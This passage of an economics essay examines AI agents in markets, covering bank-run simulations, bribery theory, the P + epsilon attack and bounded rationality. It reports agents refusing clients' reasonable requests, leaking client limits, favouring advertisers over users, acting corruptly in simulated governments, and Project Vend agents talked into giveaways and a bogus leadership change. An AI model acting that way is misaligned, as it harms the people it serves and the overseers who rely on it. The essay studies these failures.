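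A run of defaults can drive Q-learning investors out even when staying is better on average. At θ = 0.8, staying pays $1.60 on average if everyone stays. The investors replaced a tenth of their old estimate with each new result, so each default cut the estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row take it from $1.60 to $0.94, below the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of such a streak is about one in 3,000, but an investor who meets the same situation thousands of times will probably have one. By the end of training, the investors were choosing at random in fewer than 1% of rounds, so those who left had little chance to learn that staying was still good. Each investor who left also lowered the payoff for those who remained.

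In the simulations at θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and then drifted back towards redeeming. Those that gave new results less weight drifted later, and the slowest learners hardly drifted during the experiment. Milder defaults also helped. When a default paid 75 cents instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the investors switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. Steady exploration would let good results offset the bad ones, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because experiments cost real investors money. That objection has some force, although a firm could do much of the exploring in simulation before trusting an agent with a fund.

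The language-model investors needed a different remedy, because they had no false belief about the fund. When each received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ instead of the true figure, they all reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and their choices closely followed the theory. This made withdrawals more predictable but did not eliminate runs. The result comes from one language model in a very simple market, and investors running different models might not reach the same cutoff.

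Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts and other safeguards that work regardless of which kind of AI an investor uses. They also want regulators to collect data on which kinds are in use, because a market full of Q-learning investors is fragile in a different way from one full of language models.

A fund can also remove investors' reason to run. In the simulated fund, each investor who left early received $1 but cost the fund $1.25. If the fund instead paid 80 cents to each investor who left, it would sell only $1 of assets for each of them, and the payoff from staying would no longer depend on how many left. Some real funds use swing pricing, which similarly lowers the redemption price when many investors leave. Swing pricing would do less for the Q-learning investors. At θ = 0.8, it would take seven defaults in a row instead of five to drive one of them out, but an investor that had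 left would still have little chance to learn that it should have stayed.

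## Could a programmed agent be bribed?

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, treated taking a bribe as an ordinary gamble. If *p* is the probability of detection and *L* is the loss that follows, which might include a fine, the job and future pay, a self-interested official takes a bribe *b* when

$$b > pL$$

If the chance of detection is 5% and the loss is €200,000, the official refuses anything below €10,000 and accepts anything above it.

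Becker and Stigler proposed two remedies. A government can monitor officials and pay them more, so that they have more to lose, or it can give them a share of the compensation that victims claim. If the chance of detection is 5%, an official must stand to lose €600,000 to be deterred from taking a €30,000 bribe. Paying that much extra is expensive, but the government can recover some of the cost by charging new officials an entrance fee. Higher pay raises the bribe needed to corrupt an official, but homo economicus would still accept a large enough one.

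The threat of losing a salary and pension keeps a selfish official honest, but it has no effect on a program, which has neither. No bribe will sway a program that ranks bids only by price and quality, but a program that maximises income will accept any bribe that exceeds the expected cost of taking it.

Someone who wants a favour from a program can therefore offer it something that counts toward its objective. If that fails, they can feed it false information or corrupt the people who build or run it.

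### The P + epsilon attack

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority. Programs on a blockchain can hold bets or insurance policies, but they need facts about the outside world before they can pay out. SchellingCoin was a proposal for letting users vote on such facts and rewarding everyone who sided with the majority. Voters who expect each other to tell the truth therefore have an incentive to tell it themselves.

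Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a way to corrupt this vote in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is "no" and the reward for siding with the majority is *P*. An attacker promises to pay everyone who votes "yes" slightly more than the reward, *P* + ε, but only if the majority votes "no". If *P* is $100 and ε is $1, a voter earns the following.

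| | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote no | $100 | $0 |
| Vote yes, without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| Vote yes, with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

With the bribe on offer, voting yes earns $1 more than voting no if most others vote no, and $100 more if most others vote yes. Voting yes is a dominant strategy, so every self-interested voter does it. The attacker then owes no bribes, because the majority voted yes.

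The attacker needs the voters to believe the promise. An Ethereum contract can make it credible by holding the attacker's money and paying out automatically. In the laboratory bribery games, the firm had to trust the official to return the favour. With 1,000 voters, the attacker must set aside about $101,000 and expects to get all of it back.

Programs that maximise income are ideal targets for this attack. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail earns an extra dollar by joining it, so better reasoning is no protection. The scheme is safer with voters who ignore the offer on principle. If 600 of the 1,000 vote no whatever the reward, the true answer wins and the attacker has to pay the other 400 a total of about $40,000.

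One of the defences Buterin discussed was to have voters put down deposits and lose more of them the closer the vote is, up to the full amount in an even split. With deposits of $10,000, the attacker would have to promise each voter more than $10,000, or over $10 million in all. That would deter anyone without $10 million, but someone who had the money could still win the vote without spending it.

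The voters might also agree that 51% of them will vote "no" and 49% will vote "yes", so that "no", the true answer, wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. The agreement is unstable because each of the 51% can earn an extra dollar by switching. Once enough of them switch, "yes" wins and the attacker owes no bribe. Buterin thought that somebody might eventually find a cleverer version that works, but he advised preparing for the possibility that nobody would.

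*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers what happens when a rival briber interferes. Suppose the rival promises $101 to everyone who votes no if the majority votes yes. Each voter then does best by joining the minority, so the vote should split roughly in half, and one of the two bribers has to pay about half the voters. The attack now costs money, but the result of the vote is no longer much evidence of the truth.

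Buterin argued that Bitcoin had the same weakness. At the time, a computer that added a block to the ledger earned 25 bitcoins if its branch of the ledger won, and nothing if it lost. An attacker who promised 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who worked on a losing branch could in theory win over every selfish participant. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and Buterin suggested this might be because enough participants were altruistic to make attackers doubt their chances. If he was right, Bitcoin depended partly on people who did not behave like homo economicus.

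Ethereum relies on validators, computers whose owners put down a deposit and vote on the contents of the ledger. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working software for buying validators' votes, paying them to leave, or biasing the random numbers Ethereum uses. The researchers calculated that the best bribe to get a validator to leave would be 9.23 units of Ethereum's currency, or about $34,000. That figure comes from a model of profit-seeking validators, so owners who value the network for other reasons might demand more.

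### Tips and threats

Researchers can't tell from a language-model agent's code whether money would affect its decisions, so they have to offer it a bribe and observe its response.

Some users believe that models give better answers when offered a tip or threatened. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models from Google and OpenAI. It compared nine prompts, including a plain one, offers of a $1,000 or $1 trillion tip, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Each model answered each of 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times per prompt.

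Neither tips nor threats reliably changed the models' accuracy. On the science questions, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. On the engineering questions, ten were significant, but most effects were small. The largest improvement, nearly 10 percentage points for one model, came from a prompt that combined a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment with a promise of $1 billion. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

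This is weak evidence about bribery because the study measured accuracy, not loyalty. The person offering the tip wanted a correct answer, and the model already had instructions to give one. A model that can't solve a physics problem won't be able to solve it for $1,000. A bribe is usually an offer to pay someone for doing something easy that they have a duty not to do, such as choosing the second-best bid.

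### Agents in government roles

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, came closer to testing loyalty. They gave language-model agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, in a text-only simulation. The simulation software had no instructions to introduce corruption. A separate model checked the transcripts for rule-breaking, and its judgements largely matched those of human readers on a sample of 200 passages.

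The researchers used three government templates, which differed in how they concentrated power and arranged oversight. The template names do not stand for real countries. For three of the six models, the table gives the share of simulations with at least one clear case of core corruption, the study's term for direct abuse of authority or an exchange of value.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
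|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under every structure. Their "socialist" template, which spreads authority and oversight more widely, produced the least corruption in both GPT-5 mini and Claude. But the worst template differed between the two models, so an institution that restrains one model may not restrain another. Judging by the percentages, most cells of the table probably represent only about ten simulations, and a single bad passage was enough to mark a whole simulation as corrupt.

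The agents in this study could trade favours with each other, but no outsider offered them a bribe. A more direct experiment would let a bidder offer a purchasing agent credit, in an account the agent controls, for accepting a bid that is worse for the agent's owner. Gradually raising the offer would show whether the agent accepts a bribe and, if so, at what amount.

### Getting favours without paying

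In early 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench simulations. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the customers, who were Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They talked it into issuing many discount codes and giving away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

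Money had surprisingly little influence on this agent. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. A greedy shopkeeper would have taken the $85 profit and kept the tungsten cube. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, customers could get favors from the agent without bribing it.

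Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer models, improved the shopkeeper agent's tools and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on the shopkeeper's mistakes. Fixed procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

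The agents also believed unsupported claims. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The same employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to restore the original one. A couple of messages were enough to gain control over the company's approvals, which would be worth a large bribe.

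These were office pranks on models that are now old, but more systematic tests in 2026 also found plenty of disloyalty. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, had 13 models represent a client in conversations with someone whose interests might conflict with the client's. In one scenario, the agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000, and the client has told it not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. If the buyer asks for the lowest price and the agent reveals it, the client can lose $3,000.

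Nine of the 13 models failed the client in fewer than a fifth of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they also refused the client's own reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes. Li and Shi tried better instructions and extra training, but changes that reduced leaks led to more of these refusals, which made the agents less useful to the client.

In a larger set of consumer negotiations, Dylan Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) found that language models broke at least one duty to the client in 48% of the agreements they reached. Rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. A single sentence revealing the client's limit could eliminate everything the client stood to gain from negotiating. Simple rule-based programs succeeded without breaking any duty in 92% of the scenarios. This supports the idea that programs with explicit rules are harder to persuade,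 though these programs were meant to show that the test could be solved and might do worse in negotiations with a different format.

Refusing improper requests is not enough if the agent can't recognise a dishonest supplier, who has little reason to bribe an agent that will pay for defective goods anyway. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run simulated online businesses, and every model spent some of its purchasing budget on fraudulent suppliers. Demands for a membership fee succeeded only three times in the whole evaluation. The models lost far more to suppliers who made a normal-looking deal and then sent defective goods, which accounted for 53% of the money that went to fraudsters. The most profitable model ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud, because the frauds were mild enough for a business to survive them.

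### Commissions

A seller can also pay the company that operates an agent. Such payments are often legal. Travel websites, for example, earn commissions on the hotels and flights they sell. If the operator faces no penalty, *pL* is zero, so the formula for bribes gives a price close to zero, and any commission is worth taking unless customers notice and leave.

Customers may not notice when an agent steers them. *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Sponsored books made up 22.4% of choices with ordinary search, close to what chance would produce, but 61.2% with a language-model assistant. Most participants did not notice the steering.

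Liu's own study measured how far a travel agent's sales message changes a decision. One language model wrote messages knowing which packages earned a commission, and another played the traveller. The sales messages led to 11 more acceptances in 143 pairs of trials than plain descriptions of the same packages. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was five, too few to rule out chance. A longer run confirmed a small effect. Liu chose decisions that could go either way, so real travellers might be harder to steer.

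An operator's instructions seem to be enough to make a model put the operator's interests ahead of the user's. Intelligibberish's *Your AI Chatbot Would Rather Sell You Something Than Help You* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, who gave 23 models instructions that set advertising revenue against the user's interests. Most put the company's profits first. The models took no bribe, but a customer who buys an overpriced flight loses as much money as if they had.

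### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would oversee public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama presented it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". One Facebook user predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would be blamed. Sceptics also pointed out that the government had given no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation.

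Diella's work has been more modest. It began as a chatbot on the government's website and helps people apply for official documents and services. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* (*New York Times*, January 2026) that this replaced a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. Diella was also due to start summarising tender applications and assessing which bidder was best qualified. By August, the government still had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

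The document service could plausibly reduce bribery, because applicants use a website instead of dealing with a clerk who can hold up a permit until they pay. An ordinary online form has the same advantage, so the benefit does not depend on AI. Jakes notes that there is no way to measure how much corruption Diella has prevented, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs much of the government's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) says the prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that steered the agency's contracts to chosen companies. Members of the group allegedly used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw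 complaints. IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The contract to develop Diella is not among the tenders in question.

These accusations remain unproved. In August 2026 none of the accused was under indictment. The former director has since left house arrest but must report regularly to the authorities, and she was still under investigation on 12 October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

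If the allegations are true, an incorruptible program scoring the bids might not have prevented the fraud. Gazeta Shqip reports a suspicion that the tender criteria favoured particular companies. Suppose three firms bid €8 million, €9 million and €10 million, and an official has added a requirement that only the highest bidder can meet. A program that applies the rules perfectly will accept the €10 million bid, which is €2 million more than the lowest. The program also can't help a firm that has withdrawn its complaint under threat.

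Jakes also asks whether Diella's makers could program it to ignore evidence of corruption. Automation can make such people more tempting targets for bribery. The official with a price of €10,000 would turn down a firm that offered €8,000 to win one tender. But an engineer who could secretly change the scoring rule for 100 tenders might collect €8,000 on each, or €800,000 in all. Even the certainty of being caught and losing €200,000 would not deter an engineer who could keep the bribes.

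A program is easier to test than an official. An auditor can run old bids through it again with the firms' names swapped, and a ranking that changes with the names is a sign of favouritism. The auditor would still have to read the tender documents, because swapping names would not reveal a requirement written to favour one firm.

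## What is bounded rationality, and does it apply to machines?

The online-shop agents paid for defective goods, and a language model valued an asset at 30 when the earlier trades implied about 7, because they lacked information or skipped a calculation, not because of greed or fear. Herbert Simon built his theory of bounded rationality around such limits. He was an economist and a founder of AI, and he won both the Nobel prize in economics and the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers many theories that depart from perfect rationality. Simon's own version is the most useful for judging machines.

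### What full rationality demands

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces the theory of bounded rationality to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads agreed about the aims but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. The simple answer in his economics textbooks was to shift money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The officials couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

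The economist's model requires a decision-maker to know every available option and know or be able to compute what will follow from each. The decision-maker must also be certain how they will value those results, now and later, and must compare them all on one consistent scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people perform, or could perform, these computations in choices of any complexity.

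Simon estimated that the next 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10<sup>24</sup> different ways. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 million years. When Simon looked only for moves that led to a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tested. A player who searches this way settles for a good move without finding out whether it is the best.

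Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best. The standard, or aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a satisficer that starts with an unrealistic standard eventually settles for something.

In a companion paper in 1956, Simon asked how little calculation an animal needs to survive. He imagined a creature that wants only food, which lies in scattered heaps. Suppose each step brings 1,000 new spots into view and one spot in 10,000 has food. The chance that a single step reveals no food is about 90%, but the chance that 100 steps in a row reveal none is only about one in 22,000. If the creature can walk 100 steps between meals, it can wander at random, head for the first food it sees and almost never starve, without comparing heaps. How much rationality an agent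 needs therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its brain.

### Selling a house

Simon's main example was a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. He can reasonably treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory because he never has both offers in front of him.

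Simon showed that the seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the amount he can expect if he refuses that day's offer and chooses well from then on. Suppose there is one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000. On the last day he has to take whatever comes, which is worth $50,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything less. The second day's offer has a 50% chance of being higher, and offers above $50,000 average $75,000. Reaching the second day is therefore worth 0.5 × 75,000 + 0.5 × 50,000 = $62,500, which is the lowest offer he should take on the first day.

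Simon's model puts no price on waiting. Suppose instead that the seller has no deadline but each offer costs him $2,000 in advertising and mortgage payments. Let *a* be the best acceptance price in thousands of dollars. An offer of exactly *a* must be worth the same to him as paying 2 and waiting for the next one. If the next offer *x* is higher than *a*, he gains *x* − *a*. If it is lower he refuses it and is back where he started. The average gain from waiting must therefore equal the cost:

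$$\int_a^{100} \frac{x-a}{100}\,dx = \frac{(100-a)^2}{200} = 2$$

This gives (100 − *a*)<sup>2</sup> = 400, so *a* = 80. The table compares $80,000 with some other acceptance prices.

| Lowest offer accepted | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $80,000 | 2.5 | $75,000 |
| $80,000 | $90,000 | 5 | $80,000 |
| $90,000 | $95,000 | 10 | $75,000 |
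| $95,000 | $97,500 | 20 | $57,500 |

The calculation is short, but it requires the seller to know the range of offers and how likely each one is. Simon noted that finding the best acceptance price takes almost complete information about the offers in every later period. A seller without that information might start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

Such a seller can do well. If he starts at $90,000 and lowers his price by $5,000 after every refusal, he ends up with about $77,200 on average, only $2,800 less than he would get with the best rule. If he is wrong about the market and no buyer will pay more than $60,000, he still sells and keeps about $28,000, compared with about $44,500 if he had known the market fully. In that same market, a seller who had calculated a price of $80,000 from the wrong range and stuck to it would keep paying $2,000 for each offer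 and never sell.

In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated the search for a used car as an ordinary maximisation problem, in which the buyer keeps looking until another visit costs more than it is likely to save. Simon objected that a buyer who finds the original decision too complex can hardly estimate the costs and benefits of searching further. He allowed that adjustable aspirations might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimising, once the cost of search is included. Some AI researchers now propose satisficing as a safeguard against badly chosen objectives, whereas Simon proposed it because decision-makers know too little to optimise.

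### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two meanings of "rational". A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the agent's goals in the circumstances. It is procedurally rational if the agent reached it by appropriate deliberation.

The problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements has one substantively rational answer, which is the same for a genius, a fool or a computer. Someone interested in procedural rationality would ask how to find that answer and how long it takes.

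People can deliberate sensibly and still choose badly. In one kind of experiment, participants try to predict each symbol in a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always predicting X is right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and predict X about 70% of the time, so they are right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their predictions are substantively irrational, but looking for patterns is a reasonable procedure for someone who doesn't know that the sequence is random.

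Simon applied the distinction to computers as well as people. His example was the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A computer could in principle solve it by checking every route, but the number of routes grows so fast as cities are added that this soon becomes impractical. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient ways of finding good answers.

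He had also built programs on this principle. In the late 1950s he and the computer scientist Allen Newell developed the General Problem Solver, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. They took many of its methods from people who solved puzzles while thinking aloud. They argued that computers, like people, have to search selectively because their processing capacity is small compared with the problems they face.

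Simon described two ways to satisfice. One is to simplify the problem until the best answer is computable. He and three colleagues did this for factories that had to set production levels while sales fluctuated. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which has no powers higher than squares. The best production level then came from a simple linear rule, and a manager needed only a forecast of average sales, not the probability of each possible sales level. The other way is to keep the realistic detail and stop at a plan that is good enough.

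Neither approach is always better. The best solution for a simplified world can work poorly in the real one. For example, the 14 sophisticated portfolio methods could not consistently beat an equal split. A program that explicitly maximises a score has the same weakness, because it finds the highest score in the model of the world its programmer was able to build.

### Deciding how long to think

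An obvious reply to Simon is to treat thinking as one more cost. Suppose a delivery program starts with a route that costs $64 more than the best one. Each minute of computing halves the excess but costs $3 in delay. The first minute saves $32, and the next three save $16, $8 and $4. A fifth would save only $2, so the program should stop after four.

But to work this out, the program needs a measure of how far its route is from the best one, which it hasn't identified. It could estimate the gap, but that also takes time, and it would then have to choose how much time to spend on the estimate.

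The economist Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, wrote this regress as a series of problems:

$$P,\quad F(P),\quad F^2(P),\quad \ldots$$

*P* is the original problem, such as finding the best route. *F*(*P*) is the problem of how much effort to spend on *P*, and *F*<sup>2</sup>(*P*) is the problem of how much effort to spend on *F*(*P*). The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that this line of thought was fruitless. The economist Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

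Conlisk advised economists, as a practical matter, to stop at *F*(*P*), because the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. He admitted that this does not remove the difficulty, since *F*(*P*) is often more complicated than *P* and there is no obvious reason why an agent that cannot solve *P* could solve *F*(*P*). He thought that escaping the regress seems to require some principle other than optimisation, such as learning or adaptation. A satisficer escapes it, since the house seller stops at the first acceptable offer without asking whether his stopping rule is the best.

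In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good tried to keep optimisation by distinguishing ordinary rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess program with a minute for each move would examine the positions that led it to the best move it could find in that minute. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian objected in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding which positions to examine is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Requiring the program to make that decision perfectly every time would bring back the regress.

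### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution was to optimise the program instead of the individual decision. They first defined a perfectly rational agent as one that follows the best of all possible rules *f* for turning observations into actions:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{f}\, V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Here **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, *V* is the average utility of the results, weighted by how likely each environment is, and "argmax" means the choice that makes *V* largest. But there may be no computer that can follow this rule in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it would lose on time long before it finished.

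A bounded-optimal agent is the best that a particular machine can manage:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l}\, V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{over all } l \in \mathcal{L}_M$$

*M* is the machine, ℒ<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average utility when the machine runs program *l* in the environments **E**. Slow thinking automatically lowers a program's average utility, because it leads to late moves and lost games. The definition also guarantees that some program meets the standard, whereas perfect rationality may be impossible on any machine.

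One of Russell and Subramanian's applications is an automatic mail sorter that has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Their numerical example uses three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine earns nothing if no rule has finished by the deadline. The slowest rule has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected reward on its own is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for each rule, and for faster machines.

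| | Original machine | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

On the original machine, the 5-second rule is best, and running several rules in sequence does no better. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule does better than the 5-second rule. A bounded-optimal program can therefore stop being optimal when it is moved to a faster machine.

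The agent escapes the regress because it just runs its program, but the designer still has to find that program, which can be extremely hard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not identify the one that plays the best chess. Their proofs cover much simpler machines, like the sorter. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one after some fixed increase in the machine's speed.

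A bounded-optimal program need not contain an explicit objective or calculate expected utility. It might consist entirely of rules of thumb, like the trading program ZIP, which did as well in the IBM auctions as the program that maximised expected profit. Training a learning agent is a search for a good program, but it may stop well short of the best one, as it did for the agents that abandoned the better supplier.

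Limits on a machine can also change which behaviour is rational. In the 30-round bribery game, perfect reasoners who care only about money never cooperate, because they work backwards from the last round. The same argument applies to the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The economist Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium when the players are simple machines with too little memory for the length of the game. For the same reason, two simple programs might keep exchanging bribes even though two perfect reasoners would not.

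### Do faster computers loosen the bounds?

Marwala thinks that AI makes Simon's bounds on rationality flexible. He says that steady growth in processing power, which he calls Moore's law, lets machines decide faster, and that better methods of analysis let them use information that was previously hidden. His hope that machines will be more consistent than people is less convincing for language models, because some traded differently when experimenters swapped the colours of the signals.

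Marwala is clearly right that the bounds on rationality move. Simon wrote in 1976 that any strong amateur played far better chess than any existing program, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. In 2015, when Marwala was writing, no program could have run a small business from a written instruction. By September 2026, the best language model in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation had multiplied its starting money about thirtyfold, though it fell well short of a strong human strategy.

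Simon would not have disagreed. He thought that new theories and computers had already helped American firms to hold smaller stocks of goods, and he expected business decisions to keep changing as the tools improved. But better tools move the limits on rationality without removing them, and extra speed moves some limits very little. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes through 20 cities, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs nearly two years to check them all. With 21 cities it needs 39 years, so a computer twice as fast could not handle even one more city in the same time.

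Better methods help far more than faster computers. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points without checking every route, which suggests that Simon was too pessimistic about this problem. But a method that works for one problem may not work for another, and in many planning problems the number of possible solutions grows just as quickly.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes a position between Simon and Marwala. Following the psychologist Gigerenzer, he distinguishes three uses of the term "bounded rationality". Some economists use it for optimising within limits such as a budget or a finite ability to calculate, and Davidson expects AI to solve that problem. Behavioural economists use it for systematic human errors. Davidson writes that AI could remove these errors in theory but often doesn't in practice, citing an Amazon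 recruitment program that learned from old applications to prefer men. Simon used it for choice under real uncertainty, when nobody knows all the options or their probabilities, and Davidson argues that AI cannot solve this.

The mail sorter example suggests that Davidson is too optimistic about optimising within limits. Even a machine ten times as fast gets a reward of 0.65 rather than 0.7, because letters sometimes arrive before it has finished. The gap shrinks as machines improve and for many purposes will be too small to matter, but it doesn't disappear. More speed can't raise the reward above 0.7, because that would take a better rule.

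Davidson thinks Simon's problem will remain, and he takes his reason from Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, economists who argued that a central planner cannot replace markets. Much of what a planner needs to know does not exist as data. People discover it by trading, and they could not put some of it into words. A family may not know what it would pay for a house by the sea until it sees one for sale. Davidson concludes that AI can collect information but cannot produce this kind of knowledge in advance.

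This is a good argument against central planning by computer, which is his main target, but it is weaker against a programmed agent that takes part in a market. The pricing agents started with no knowledge of demand and learned what customers would pay by charging different prices. An agent can learn from trading much as a person does, but it has to make the trades first, and a faster processor does not make customers arrive any sooner.

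Likewise, with unlimited computing power the house seller could work out the best acceptance price for any set of probabilities, but he still would not know what the next buyer will offer. If he has seen only three offers, he has little evidence about the range of possible offers, and analysing those three more thoroughly won't tell him much more.

Some problems have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can tell, for any program and input, whether the computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite the halting problem and Gödel's related theorems about unprovable statements as reasons why pursuing perfect rationality in machines may be futile. That seems right for a machine meant to answer every possible question,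 but it matters less for everyday economic choices, since an agent comparing three bids for office furniture will never need to solve the halting problem.

Competition is a more practical limit. Simon pointed out in 1976 that when a few firms supply a market, the most profitable choice for each depends on what the others do, so maximising profit has no clear meaning until a firm assumes something about its rivals. More computing power lets a firm work out more consequences of its assumption, but its rivals can buy the same computers. The language-model investors in the simulated fund had this problem. They did the arithmetic correctly but made different guesses about each other.

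## Do limits on computation create biases of their own?

Limits on computation can create biases even in an agent that has no feelings. A bias, such as loss aversion, pushes choices in the same direction every time. An agent that can't compute the best choice may also make mistakes that aren't biases. For example, a program that forecasts demand ten units too high on some days and ten too low on others will be about right on average over a year.

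### Hard problems

A shopper in a store with 30 different items can buy or leave each one, which makes 2<sup>30</sup> possible baskets, or about a billion. A computer that checks a billion baskets a second will find the best one in about a second. With 60 items it takes over 36 years, and with 70 items over 37,000 years.

A problem with a large number of possible baskets can still be easy to solve. Suppose each item has a fixed value to the shopper, prices are in whole dollars and the budget is $1,000. A program can find the best basket for every budget from $1 to $1,000 using only the first item, then using the first two, and so on. For each budget, it only has to compare adding the new item with leaving it out, so 60 items take 60,000 comparisons. This shortcut can fail when an item's value depends on what else is in the basket, as a printer's value depends on ink.

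Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Doubling the number of items from 30 to 60 multiplies its square by four, but multiplies the number of different baskets that can be chosen from those items by about a billion.

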